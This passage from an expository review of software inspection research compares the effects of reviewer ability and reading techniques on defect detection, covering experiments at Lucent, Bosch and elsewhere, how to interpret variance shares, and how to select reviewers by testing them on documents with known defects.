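The main conclusion drawn from the compiler inspections, that a reading technique would make a difference, goes beyond the data. The inspections showed that structure mattered little and that differences between reviewers mattered a good deal, but they never compared one technique with another. The better reviewers' advantage might have come from talent or years of practice that instructions could not convey. Systematic reading techniques were still a reasonable thing to try next, and Porter and Votta's separate experiments on requirements documents gave some reason for optimism.

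By contrast, *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a later set of lecture slides summarizing the same work, gives "reviewer expertise" as the best explanation so far of how well inspections work. Yet one of its supporting points is that improved methods of individual analysis significantly improved performance, which is a finding about instructions. The slides seem to use "expertise" for everything that happens while a person reads alone, as opposed to in the group. In that broad sense the claim is well supported, but it doesn't help a manager choose between hiring better reviewers and writing better instructions.

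The Lucent study partly supports the theory of Sauer and colleagues. Individuals mattered more than team size or the number of sessions, but the theory also requires expertise to matter more than reading technique, and the study did not include reading technique in the comparison.

### Preparation time at another Lucent site

Some reviewers may find more defects simply because they read for longer. *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) studied this using records of 340 reviews from a Lucent site in Nuremberg that developed optical networking equipment. Of these reviews, 145 were of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code.

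The researchers used path analysis, a set of regressions arranged according to a diagram of assumed causes. In their diagram, the size of a document affects how much effort reviewers put into preparation, and both size and effort affect how many defects they find. The researchers took logarithms and reported the results in standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.77 means that when preparation effort is one standard deviation higher, the number of defects found is 0.77 standard deviations higher on average, for documents of the same size.

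| | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of preparation effort on defects found | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Total effect of document size on defects found | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

For specifications, the total effect of size is the sum of a direct effect of 0.11 and an indirect effect of about 0.13 (0.17 × 0.77), which arises because larger documents get more preparation. Effort had a stronger effect than size for specifications and code, but the two were practically equal for designs.

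Preparation effort here is the total for all reviewers, so it rises when more people take part or when each person works harder. Laitenberger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effort per reviewer, which still accounted for 49 percent of the variation in defects found in specifications, 42 percent in designs and 29 percent in code.

On the compiler project, by contrast, the correlation between a reviewer's preparation time and the number of defects that person found was only 0.26, or about 7 percent of the variation. One likely reason for the gap is that the Nuremberg records include minor defects. A reviewer with another hour can usually find more minor defects, but may not find another fault that would make the program fail.

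The two groups also disagreed about whether to treat preparation time as a cause. Porter and colleagues left it out of their model because the influence can run in both directions. Reviewers who read for longer may find more defects, but those who find more also need longer to examine and record them. Laitenberger and colleagues quoted the call by Porter's group to investigate both directions and said they would do so. However, their diagram has an arrow only from effort to defects, and a regression based on it cannot show how much of the association runs the other way. If much of it does, forcing reviewers to spend more hours would achieve less than the coefficients suggest.

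Their model also has no term for individual reviewers. Laitenberger and colleagues describe the Nuremberg reviewers as generally very experienced and say that they used no particular reading technique. A conscientious expert may both prepare for longer and find more defects per hour, in which case the measured effect of effort partly reflects differences between reviewers. So this study, like the compiler study, cannot show whether the reviewer or the technique matters more. It does give a reason to check how long people read before concluding that one is more skilled than another, since the difference may come from a shortage of time, which a manager can fix.

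More time has diminishing returns, according to the researchers. They modelled the number of defects found as *α* × effort^*β*, with *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* were 0.5, doubling the effort would find about 41 percent more defects, and doubling it again would find another 41 percent more but take twice as much extra effort. They suggested that tiredness might be one cause, and that the defects left until last tend to be harder to find. Where additional hours were no longer worthwhile, they recommended looking into other techniques.

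### Why a variance share is not the available gain

Suppose the Lucent researchers had varied the reading technique and it had accounted for 7 percent of the variation. A manager would be wrong to conclude from this that techniques hardly matter, as an invented case shows.

A company's reviewers find 50 percent of the defects on average when they read ad hoc. The standard deviation of their scores is 15 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of them score between 35 and 65 percent. A new technique adds 8 points to the score of every reviewer who uses it. The company gives the technique to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and tests them all.

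The variance that comes from differences between reviewers is 15², or 225. Reviewers with the technique are on average 4 points above the overall mean and those without it are 4 points below, so the variance that comes from the technique is 4², or 16. The technique's share is therefore:

16 ÷ (225 + 16) ≈ 7%

Reviewers account for the other 93 percent of the difference, about 14 times the technique's share. Yet if the company now gives the technique to everyone, its average detection rate will rise from 50 to 58 percent, so an average reviewer would find 80 more of every 1,000 defects. That could easily be worth more than the cost of writing the instructions and teaching people to use them.

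The variance share is small because it depends on how much each factor varied in the study, as well as on how much that factor helps. In the table, the technique stays the same and only the circumstances in which the company tests it change.

| Spread of reviewers (standard deviation) | Reviewers using the technique | Technique's variance share | Gain for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Half | 7% | 8 points |
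| 15 points | One in ten | 2% | 8 points |
| 5 points | Half | 39% | 8 points |
| 15 points | All | 0% | 8 points |

In the last row, the technique explains none of the differences between reviewers because they all use it. In the third row, it looks far more important because the reviewers are more alike. A company with a carefully selected staff would therefore tend to find that technique explains a larger share of the differences than a company with a mixed staff would, even if both benefited equally from it.

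In the Lucent experiment, for example, a lone reviewer did worse than a team, and the researchers stopped using lone reviewers after the first phase for that reason. But only 7 of the 88 inspections relied on one person, so even a serious disadvantage in those seven could add little to the variation across all 88. The effect was even harder to see because 30 inspections counted as having one-person teams in the model, although in 23 of them a second person read the same code in another session. The model had no separate term for code that only one person had read. An organisation that took the 2 percent share to mean that structure never matters might assign a single reviewer to everything, and would probably find fewer defects.

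Changing the structure of a review can also reduce reviewing effort without changing the number of defects found. In the original experiment, Porter and colleagues found that teams of two did as well as teams of four, and that effort rose with the number of reviewers. They suggested that cutting the standard team from four to two could save significant effort. A table of what explains the number of defects found would not show this saving, because that number stays the same.

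A manager deciding whether to change the structure should look at the difference in average results and at how large a difference the study could have detected. Porter and colleagues simulated their experiment before relying on it and concluded that with as few as five inspections of each kind they could reliably detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. This limit depended heavily on how much the number of defects varied between pieces of code. A benefit of 8 points, like the invented technique's, would only just have been detectable, and one of 3 or 4 points could have been missed.

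The same caution applies to the reviewers' share. Reviewers account for 93 percent of the variance in the invented company, but that figure doesn't measure how much the company would gain by choosing better ones. The company gains 15 points each time it replaces an average reviewer with one who is a standard deviation better, provided it can identify the better reviewers and persuade them to do the work. That is nearly twice the gain from the technique. If every document needs the whole staff, the company can't make such replacements. A company that can choose its reviewers could also use the technique, which would raise an able reviewer's score from 65 percent to 73 percent.

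## Experiments that vary the technique and measure the reviewers

To compare the effects of reviewers and reading techniques, an experiment has to give people different instructions and also show how much people with the same instructions differed. The Lucent compiler study did not vary the instructions. Results from experiments that meet both conditions are mixed. When Porter and Votta tested professionals at Lucent, changing the technique made more difference than changing the team. At Bosch Telecom, the two mattered about equally. In an Australian experiment that scored people individually, the choice among three techniques mattered less than who was reading.

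For each experiment, the gap is the difference between the average detection rates of two techniques. The spread is the standard deviation of detection rates among people, or teams, who used the same technique. Both are in percentage points.

Writers on software often express individual differences as a ratio of best to worst instead. Laitenberger and colleagues, who ran the Bosch experiment, cite earlier findings that experienced developers with equivalent backgrounds differ by ratios ranging from 4 to 1 to 25 to 1. Such a ratio depends only on the best and worst performers, and it is undefined if the worst finds nothing. But the underlying observation that individuals differ widely is sound. Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, also notes that reviewers' performance varies widely even when they use the same technique.

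### Giving each reviewer a narrower task

Porter and Votta compared ad hoc reading and a checklist with scenarios, which are procedures for finding one class of fault each. When a three-person team used scenarios, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. Six teams of Lucent professionals each read two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Sixteen teams of graduate students had earlier done the same exercise. The table shows the average share of known faults that a team reported, weighting the two specifications equally.

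| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional teams | 26% | 16% | 38% |
| Student teams | 37% | 33% | 51% |

Scenarios did best in both groups, even though Porter and Votta estimated that scenarios covered only about half the faults that the checklist covered. The gain over ad hoc reading was 12 points for professionals and 14 for students. Both gains were larger than the standard deviation among teams that read the same specification with the same technique. Calculated from each team's published results, that standard deviation was about 8 points for professionals and 9 for students.

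However, there were only six teams, and three of them used the same technique both times. If one of those three was unusually good, its ability would look like an effect of its technique. In the analysis of variance, the effects of technique and team membership overlap heavily. Considered separately, technique accounts for about 64 percent of the variation among the professionals' results and team membership for about 66 percent.

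The three teams that changed technique offer a partial check. One moved from the checklist to scenarios, and its detection rate rose from 17 percent to at least 27 percent. Another moved from ad hoc reading to scenarios, and its rate rose from 27 percent to at least 31 percent. The third moved from ad hoc reading to the checklist and did not improve. Each team read a different specification each time, but the specification made almost no difference to the professionals' results. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since Porter and Votta never moved a team from scenarios to another technique. They worried that people who had learned a systematic procedure would keep using it.

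Professionals found statistically significantly fewer faults with the checklist than without it. However, one team produced half of the checklist results, so the difference may reflect that team more than the checklist. There were more students than professionals, and the students' results with and without the checklist did not differ significantly.

Laitenberger and colleagues had more reviewers, 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom who mostly considered themselves experienced in C. They took part in three runs of 20 people each. Everyone read one piece of code with a checklist of 27 questions and another from the perspective of a tester or a code analyst. The testers devised test cases and worked through the code by hand to see what it would do with them. The code analysts worked out what each function did and compared that with the specification. Half the developers started with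 the checklist and half with a perspective.

The code contained between 8 and 16 known defects. The researchers then randomly paired the developers, one tester with one analyst, and scored each pair on the defects that at least one member had found while reading alone. One developer dropped out, which left 29 pairs.

Pairs found more defects with perspectives than with the checklist in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 points. The standard deviation between pairs was 16, 21 and 14 points, so the average gain was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Laitenberger and colleagues report a larger effect, 1.08 standard deviations, because they adjusted for the same pairs using both techniques. That adjustment is useful for planning another experiment of the same design, but it exaggerates the effect of technique relative to the differences between reviewers.

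They also overstated the strength of their evidence. They combined the three runs into a single test and reported a probability of 0.000016 that chance alone would produce such a result. Their formula calls for six degrees of freedom, but they used two. With six, the probability is about 0.001, which is still strong evidence of a real gain. The same error affects their claim that reviewers using perspectives spend less reading time per defect, where the probability should be about 0.03 instead of 0.001.

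Longer reading might explain some of the gain, but not all of it. Nobody had a time limit, and in the first run developers spent an average of 146 minutes with a perspective and 115 with the checklist. But in the third run, which had the largest gain, developers spent less time with a perspective (151 minutes) than with the checklist (168).

Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, got a similar result with 18 practitioners who read software design diagrams in teams of three. Teams found 58 percent of the defects when they used perspectives, 41 percent more than when they used a checklist. That implies a checklist average of about 41 percent, or 17 points lower.

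This experiment is a poor guide to how much reviewers differ, because the published results leave out two people who performed very differently from everyone else. The researchers attributed the difference to inexperience. Including those two did not change the conclusions about the techniques, but excluding them makes reviewers look more alike than they would be on an ordinary staff.

### An experiment with no clear winner

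McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2009) scored reviewers individually in *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques*. They asked 36 students and 26 professionals to find 14 seeded defects in about 200 lines of Java, and assigned each person one of three techniques, rotating through the techniques as people arrived.

Some reviewers used a checklist. Others used use-case reading, in which they followed an example of someone using the system through a diagram of how the program's parts call each other, and checked the code wherever the diagram led to it. The rest used usage-based reading, a refinement in which the examples are ordered by importance to users. The table shows the average number of defects found, with the standard deviation in brackets.

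| | Checklist | Use-case reading | Usage-based reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.2 (2.5) | 1.7 (1.7) | 3.4 (2.7) |
| Professionals | 5.6 (1.9) | 4.4 (1.9) | 5.2 (3.6) |

The gap between the techniques with the highest and lowest averages was 12 percentage points for students and 9 for professionals, and neither gap was statistically significant. The standard deviation within a technique was larger, at about 17 points for students and 18 for professionals. The professionals' figure is less certain because the standard errors reported with it do not match the standard deviations.

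Professionals did significantly better than students, finding 36 percent of the defects on average compared with 20 percent. But in both groups the worst reviewer found no defects and the best found 10, so being a professional was a poor predictor of how many defects a particular person would find.

The lack of a significant difference between techniques is weak evidence that they work equally well. Few people used each technique and their results varied widely, so the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 20 points or more. It would probably have missed a gain as large as the one at Bosch.

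The participants also had little preparation. They received a sheet describing their technique, and the students had probably had at most one lecture on inspections. McMeekin and colleagues therefore tested what happens when an organisation gives people instructions without teaching them the technique, as many organisations do. At Bosch, by contrast, a trainer explained each technique in detail, using the company's own code, before the developers applied it.

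### The gap beside the spread

The next table gathers these results, all in percentage points. Most figures are simple calculations from the published averages and standard deviations. For the Java experiment, the gap is between the best and worst of three techniques.

| Experiment | Comparison | Gap between techniques | Spread between teams | Spread between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Votta, professionals | Scenarios against ad hoc | 12 | 8 | Not reported |
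| | Scenarios against checklist | 22 | 8 | Not reported |
| Porter and Votta, students | Scenarios against ad hoc | 14 | 9 | Not reported |
| | Scenarios against checklist | 18 | 9 | Not reported |
| Laitenberger and colleagues, run 1 | Perspectives against checklist | 13 | 16 | Not reported |
| Run 2 | Perspectives against checklist | 9 | 21 | Not reported |
| Run 3 | Perspectives against checklist | 15 | 14 | Not reported |
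| McMeekin and colleagues, students | Highest against lowest | 12 | No teams | 17 |
| McMeekin and colleagues, professionals | Highest against lowest | 9 | No teams | 18 |

The gaps are fairly similar across the experiments, except for the large ones between scenarios and the checklist. The spreads vary more and are smallest for teams of three, where strong members can make up for weak ones.

Pairs at Bosch found about 68 percent of the defects on average, as two people would if they read independently and each had a 43 percent chance of finding any given defect. By the same rough calculation, the 17-point spread between pairs (the average of the three runs) implies a spread of about 21 points between individual developers. The gain from perspectives averaged 12 points for a pair, so it looks smaller compared with the spread between individuals than with the spread between pairs.

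The table supports the view that people differ more than techniques do, at least when reviewers work alone. Like a variance share, this difference does not show that an organisation gains more by concentrating on people than on techniques.

### How much of the spread is luck

All these experiments measured people once or twice, and a single score mixes skill with luck. Suppose a professional in the Java experiment had exactly a 36 percent chance of finding each of the 14 defects. That person would find five on average, but could easily find three one day and seven the next. The standard deviation from chance alone would be:

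√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 14) ≈ 13 percentage points

The observed spread among professionals was 18 points. Variances add, so the spread not due to chance is √(18² − 13²), or about 12 points. The same calculation for students gives about 13. In both groups, the real differences between reviewers were therefore smaller than the observed spread, but still large.

This calculation probably overstates the role of luck, because it treats all 14 defects as equally hard to find. If some are obvious and others nearly invisible, chance affects the total less. But besides lasting skill, the remaining variation reflects how tired reviewers were, how long they kept reading, and how well the program suited their backgrounds. The student who found 10 defects spent 78 minutes on the task, 24 more than any other student with a checklist, and may have been more skilled, more patient, or both.

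Scoring the same people twice is a better way to separate skill from luck. Each Bosch pair read two pieces of code, one with each technique, and Laitenberger and colleagues report that the correlation between the pairs' two results was 0.77 in the first run, 0.78 in the second and 0.03 in the third. In the first two runs, a pair that did well on one piece of code usually did well on the other, but in the third, the earlier score did not help predict the later one.

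The three correlations average about 0.53, which suggests that roughly half of the variance between pairs carried over from one reading to the next. The standard deviation of the lasting differences would then be 17 × √0.53, or about 12 points, which is also the average gain from perspectives. On these figures, replacing an average pair with one that was reliably a standard deviation better would have helped about as much as replacing the checklist with perspectives.

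With only 9 or 10 pairs in each run, these correlations are very imprecise. Removing one unusual pair raises the third to 0.20. The design may also have lowered the correlations, because half the pairs used the checklist on the piece of code that the other half read from perspectives. If one piece was harder, some pairs would have scored badly with the checklist and the rest with perspectives, even if each pair's skill stayed the same. So lasting differences between pairs could easily have been larger than 12 points.

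The professional teams at Lucent showed little sign of lasting differences. Their detection rates spread over about 8 points, and chance alone could produce a spread of about 7 or 8 points at those rates for documents with 42 and 26 faults. The individual developers may still have differed in ability, because randomly drawn teams tend to be more alike than their members are.

### Why a team can gain more than its members

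A technique that divides the work may make the team more thorough even if it makes each reviewer less thorough. Laitenberger and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which two reviewers share a document, each with a perspective that focuses on half of the defects. Each reviewer is more likely than a checklist user to find the defects in that half and less likely to find the others.

If a perspective gives someone an 80 percent chance of finding a defect in the chosen half and a 12 percent chance in the other half, that person will find 46 percent of the defects on average. A checklist user with a 50 percent chance of finding any defect will do better. But each defect now has one reviewer who is likely to see it. The chance that at least one of the pair finds it is:

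1 − (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 82%

Two checklist users would find 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent, of the defects. The table shows this case and two others that Laitenberger and colleagues simulated.

| Chance in own half | Chance in other half | One reviewer finds | The pair finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (checklist) | 50% (checklist) | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 46% | 63% | 89% | 37% |
| 80% | 12% | 46% | 82% | 10% |
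| 60% | 10% | 35% | 64% | 6% |

The model shows that a perspective helps when it makes a reviewer much better at finding certain defects, whether or not it reduces duplication. Many advocates of dividing the work had wrongly assumed that it helps because reviewers stop finding the same defects. The pair in the second row gets the best result even though it duplicates more work than the checklist users do. The pair in the last row duplicates the least but gets the worst result, because its members gain little in their own half and neglect the other. Cooper raises the same difficulty when he says it is unclear how far a reviewer should pursue one concern before the risk of ignoring others outweighs the benefit.

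Reading from a tester's perspective might help a pair of reviewers but serve a lone reviewer less well than a checklist would, so an organisation with only one reviewer should be wary of evidence from teams. Readers cannot tell whether this happened in the Bosch experiment, because Laitenberger and colleagues did not publish individual detection rates.

The model also gives a reason not to dismiss a technique just because individuals do no better with it. But this is a weak defence of the techniques in the Java experiment, because use-case and usage-based reading gave everyone the same examples to follow, so a team had no division of labour to benefit from.

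### Whether the gains are reliable

Other experiments have given less consistent results. Laitenberger and colleagues describe one in which Cheng and Jeffery compared ad hoc reading with a technique that had each student look for faults in one kind of element of a system, such as its inputs or its files. The students who read ad hoc found more faults, but Cheng and Jeffery thought differences in experience had biased the result. Two other student experiments failed to reproduce the advantage of Porter and Votta's scenarios. The researchers said the students lacked knowledge of the subject and had too many new things to learn at once. A combined analysis of five experiments on these scenarios favoured them overall, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

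Usage-based reading has a similar record. Thelin and colleagues found it significantly better than a checklist, as did two later replications, according to McMeekin and colleagues. Those experiments used design documents, whereas McMeekin and colleagues used code. Preparation also differed. Rainer and Pedersen report that the 23 students in the original trial had a 45-minute introduction to their technique, including a practice exercise, the day before.

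Small experiments produce some of this inconsistency because reviewers differ widely. If the true gain is 12 points and each experiment can reliably detect only gains of 20 or more, many will show no significant gain and a few will overestimate it.

When a technique did badly, researchers blamed the reviewers' inexperience or unfamiliarity with the material. These explanations are hard to test because researchers offered them only after a disappointing result. If they are right, though, the benefit of a technique depends on who uses it, which would support the theory of Sauer and colleagues.

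The people who ran the successful trials also had a stake in the results. Porter and Votta tested scenarios that they had written, and Laitenberger had worked on perspective-based reading before he tested it at Bosch. He and his colleagues also decided whether an unexpected report was a true defect, sometimes after discussing it with the programmer. There is no sign that they favoured one technique, and a developer's enthusiasm may just lead to better training. But a company that uses the same instructions without such enthusiastic trainers should expect a smaller gain.

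The experiments give reasonably good evidence that a technique helps when a trainer teaches it and it gives team members different tasks, but much weaker evidence that unfamiliar instructions help a reviewer working alone.

### Whether the best technique depends on skill

If skilled reviewers did best with one technique and unskilled reviewers with another, an average across all reviewers would be misleading for both groups. These experiments show little sign of such a difference, but they were not good tests for it.

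At Lucent, the techniques ranked the same for professionals and students, with scenarios first, ad hoc reading second and the checklist last. But the professionals found fewer faults than the students with every technique, probably because the specifications used a formal notation and the students were taking a graduate course in formal methods. Familiarity with that kind of document probably mattered more than working in software.

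In the Java experiment, students and professionals both found the fewest defects with use-case reading. Professionals found the most with the checklist and students found the most with usage-based reading, but the differences were less than half a defect on average, which is too small to justify assigning different techniques to the two groups.

Both comparisons use status as a substitute for skill, and the Java results show that it is a poor one. A better test would score all reviewers on one document, divide them into a stronger and a weaker group, and then compare techniques within each group on another document. The Bosch data come closest to this design because every pair read twice, but Laitenberger and colleagues did not analyse them this way.

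They did observe that pairs' results varied less with perspectives than with the checklist. They suggested that detailed steps leave less room for personal differences, in which case weaker reviewers would gain most. A simpler explanation is that strong pairs had little left to gain. A pair that finds eight of ten defects with a checklist can find at most two more with another technique, while a pair that finds four can find up to six more.

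The professionals at Lucent showed the opposite pattern. Their detection rates ranged from 12 to 19 percent with the checklist and from 27 to 55 percent with scenarios, which had both the best average and the widest range. Each technique had only four results, so this could easily be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that detailed instructions always make reviewers more alike.

Reviewers' opinions of a technique are probably a poor guide to how many defects it will help them find. At Bosch, 34 of the 60 developers said the checklist was the easiest technique to use and only 11 chose perspectives, although the developers found more defects with perspectives. Professionals in the Java experiment complained that the checklist was restrictive and drew their attention to the program's structure instead of its business logic, yet those who used it found the most defects on average.

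## Choosing reviewers: experience, credentials and tests with known defects

An organisation can benefit from choosing better reviewers only if it can identify them in advance. Experience and qualifications, which employers usually look at, predict only weakly how many defects a person will find, and sometimes people with more of them find fewer defects. Testing candidates on a document with known defects is more direct, although a short test exaggerates the differences between them.

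### Carver's search for predictors

For his 2003 dissertation, Carver tried to find out which parts of a reviewer's background matter. He reanalysed experiments with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and with students at two American universities, then compared the results with four replications in Brazil.

The largest experiment took place in a graduate course at the University of Maryland in 1997. About 65 students looked for defects in specifications for a cash machine and a parking garage. On each document, the weakest student found 7 percent of the defects and the strongest found at least 75 percent. The students had reported whether they had used each of seven skills on an industry project. The table shows the average share of defects found across both documents.

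| Skill | Students without industrial experience of it | Students with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | 29.7% | 32.9% | +3.2 |
| Use cases | 31.4% | 32.5% | +1.1 |
| Software design | 28.2% | 32.6% | +4.4 |
| Structured design | 31.3% | 31.6% | +0.3 |
| Object-oriented design | 32.3% | 30.6% | −1.7 |
| Functional testing | 30.6% | 32.0% | +1.4 |
| Equivalence partitioning | 31.3% | 34.9% | +3.6 |

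None of these differences is statistically significant. The probabilities Carver reports imply a standard deviation of about 14 points, so even the largest difference, for software design, is about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the class had design experience, so an employer who required it would have gained only about one point over the class average.

There were far fewer NASA professionals. In 1994, seven with at least five years as developers found 19.7 percent of the defects on average, while five with three years or less found 18.3 percent. In 1995, when the researchers used clearer documents, the more experienced group found 44.8 percent and the less experienced group 33.7 percent, with seven people in each. Carver calculated a probability of 0.063 that a gap this large would arise by chance. But his calculation treats each person's four readings as if they came from four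 different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Carver's main advice on choosing reviewers is to include people with testing experience, because testers also have to analyse a product for faults. In the 1995 NASA experiment, reviewers with testing experience found 44.0 percent of the defects on average, against 36.1 percent for those without. They were also ahead by 3 and 8 points in two courses at the University of Southern California, but slightly behind in the 1994 NASA experiment. None of these four differences is significant, so testing experience is a reasonable tiebreaker between similar candidates but not a good reason to reject anyone.

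Inspection experience was an even poorer predictor of success. In all three comparisons from the California courses, students who had done inspections in industry found fewer defects than those who had not, by 8 to 10 points. Carver suggests that they may have learned a different style of inspection, or that the detailed instructions disrupted their usual way of working. Chance could also explain the difference, since no comparison included more than eight experienced students.

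Carver also concludes that reviewers of requirements should know the subject matter, and that this knowledge is less important for reviewing designs. The evidence for the claim about designs is weak. In a 1999 experiment at Maryland, people who knew the subject found 11.6 percent of the defects in designs, while those who did not found 24.3 percent, a highly significant difference. However, all the people with subject knowledge read the parking garage design, and all but one of the others read a design for a system that bundles loans for resale. The difference may have arisen because the parking garage defects were harder to find.

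Two of the Brazilian replications used relatively inexperienced students, and the other two used graduate students and industrial developers. With a checklist, the less experienced groups found about 12 percent of the defects on average, and the more experienced groups found about 15 percent. All the participants spoke Portuguese as their first language and read the documents in English, which may have hidden some of their skill. In most comparisons, those who rated their English reading higher found more defects. An employer who hires reviewers to work in a second language should probably check how well they read it.

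### Why these findings are only leads

Carver rightly describes his conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. His results on background fill 71 tables, many with several comparisons, so some differences would look significant even if no kind of experience mattered. He also wrote the hypotheses to fit the data. When a new experiment disagreed with one, he usually added a condition, for example that the experience helps only reviewers who read without a detailed procedure. Each condition may be right, but adding exceptions this way makes the hypotheses hard to refute.

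Carver revised one hypothesis in the wrong direction. He had proposed that experience of creating designs from requirements would not help reviewers who used certain techniques. In Brazil, people with this experience found more defects in most comparisons, but his new version states that such experience does not help with any technique.

His own experiment in 2002 shows how easily results from small groups can change. Students with more than a year of industrial experience as testers found 22.1 percent of the defects in the parking garage specification, while less experienced students with the same instructions found 26.5 percent. When he removed one unusual student from each group, the experienced students did better, finding 24.1 percent compared with 21.8 percent.

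### Degrees and job history

Two later experiments tested more professionals. The first, reported in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections* (Carver, Nagappan and Page, 2008), involved over 70 professionals at Microsoft. Those with degrees unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees. A master's degree or doctorate made no significant difference, and neither did previous experience in industry. Experience in writing requirements was the only kind that had a significant effect.

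Albayrak and Carver (2014) repeated the experiment with 69 professional developers at three companies in Turkey. They report broadly consistent results in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*. People with degrees related to software engineering were again less effective.

One possible explanation is that people trained in software fill gaps in a specification without noticing, like the designer who repairs the refund rule by drawing a branch for "otherwise". Someone from another field may be more likely to stop and ask what the sentence means. Another is that hiring skews the comparison against computer scientists, because a person who gets a software job without the usual degree may have had to be unusually capable in other ways, such as careful reading.

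The replication makes chance a less likely explanation, but Albayrak and Carver reused the original materials with some changes, so a peculiarity of those materials could have affected both experiments. Both experiments also concerned requirements, whereas reviewers of program code need to understand the programming language, which a history degree, for example, doesn't teach. The results are a good reason to stop requiring a computer science degree for people who review requirements, but they only weakly support preferring candidates without one.

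The finding about writing requirements is easier to act on, since an employer can ask candidates whether they have written the kind of document they would review, but Carver's earlier data do not consistently support it. When NASA's professionals used their usual technique in 1994, those who had written requirements found 25.7 percent of the defects and the others found 14.6 percent. In 1995, those who had written requirements found fewer, 32.9 percent compared with 38.6 percent.

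All these studies compared people who were already working in software or studying it, so they can't show that experience is useless. In the Java experiment by McMeekin and colleagues, professionals did significantly better than students. People may need some experience to understand what they are reading, but further years may add little.

### A correlation of 0.18

Among Wong and Wilson's 192 undergraduates, the correlation between experience of reviewing software and the number of true defects found was 0.18. Squared, this means that reviewing experience accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the number of defects found.

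Experience correlated somewhat more strongly with how well students described what they found. Students who had reviewed before tended to submit fewer incomplete reports, which identified a defect but lacked the detail to show that it was real (a correlation of −0.26). They submitted about as many false positives as other students (−0.04).

Only about a quarter of the students had any reviewing experience, and the average was three months. A correlation tends to be low when most people are alike on one of the measures, so experience might predict results better among candidates whose careers range from one year to twenty. But the professionals at Microsoft presumably varied more in experience than undergraduates do, and industrial experience did not significantly predict their results either.

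Wong and Wilson also conclude that having worked in the software industry improves performance, but their figures do not support this for defects found. They mark a correlation of 0.05 between industry experience and true defects as statistically significant. With 192 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the level they used, and more if they calculated it from fewer people, as they probably did for training. Students with industry experience did submit somewhat fewer incomplete reports (a correlation of −0.18).

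### Testing candidates on known defects

Carver came to distrust self-reported experience and recommended that researchers test people's knowledge of testing instead. An employer can go further and use a work sample, a short piece of the job. Candidates read a document with known defects, and the employer scores what they report.

The test document should resemble the ones the reviewers will review in subject, length and difficulty. Seeded defects are convenient, but Carver warns that results based on them apply only so far as those defects resemble natural ones. A company can avoid this problem by using an old document whose defects were found later, in testing or in use. However, current employees may remember those defects, and the record leaves out any that nobody found.

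All candidates should get the same instructions and the same amount of time. Otherwise, the test may favor those with more free time. If reviewers will use a checklist or another technique on the job, candidates should use it in the test, because the person who does best without it may not do best with it.

Someone then has to judge every report that doesn't match the list of known defects. If a report describes a real defect the employer overlooked, the employer should add it to the list and score everyone again.

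The employer must also decide how much false positives matter. Suppose candidate A finds 12 of 20 defects and reports 4 false positives, while candidate B finds 13 and reports 30. Wong and Wilson's measure of net defects subtracts the number of false positives from the number of true defects found, so A scores 8 and B scores −17. This measure makes sense only if a false positive does as much harm as finding a true defect does good.

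If finding a defect saves five hours of later work and rejecting a false report takes 15 minutes, the results are much closer:

A: 12 × 5 − 4 × 0.25 = 59 hours saved

B: 13 × 5 − 30 × 0.25 = 57.5 hours saved

If rejecting a false report takes only five minutes, B scores higher. An employer should estimate these figures before scoring anyone, since they may be tempted to choose the formula that favours a candidate who interviewed well. Defects also differ in importance. Carver proposed reanalysing his results by severity, and an employer could likewise give more credit for a defect that would lose customers' money than for one that would briefly confuse a programmer.

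### How much selection gains

A test score partly reflects luck, so the best scorers are usually not as good as their scores suggest. The invented company whose reviewers find an average of 50 percent of defects, with a standard deviation of 15 points, shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose those figures come from a test with 20 defects that are equally hard to find, and that finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. The same calculation as for the Java experiment gives the standard deviation from chance alone:

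√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 11 percentage points

The spread in true ability is therefore about √(15² − 11²), or 10 points. The reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variance in scores that reflects true ability, is:

10² ÷ 15² ≈ 0.44

A candidate's expected advantage over the average is their advantage in the test multiplied by the test's reliability. Someone who scores 65 percent, 15 points above average, should therefore be expected to find about 57 percent of the defects in a similar document. Hiring a reviewer who is a standard deviation better can bring the gain of 15 points only if the company measures true ability perfectly and the true spread is 15 points.

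Now suppose the company tests a large pool of candidates and takes the top quarter. If scores follow a normal distribution, this group will average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or about 19 points. Multiplying by the reliability gives the gain the company should expect in later work:

1.27 × 15 × 0.44 ≈ 8.5 percentage points

That is about the same as the 8 points the company would gain from the invented reading technique, and more than it would gain by choosing reviewers by experience. If the correlation between reviewing experience and test scores were 0.18, as Wong and Wilson found, choosing the most experienced quarter would gain about 3.4 points (1.27 × 15 × 0.18).

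A longer test leaves less to luck. The next table keeps the true spread at 10 points and changes only the number of defects.

| Defects in the test | Spread from chance | Reliability | Gain from taking the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 0.29 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 0.44 | 8.5 points |
| 60 | 6 points | 0.71 | 10.7 points |
| 120 | 5 points | 0.83 | 11.6 points |
| Perfect test | 0 points | 1.00 | 12.7 points |

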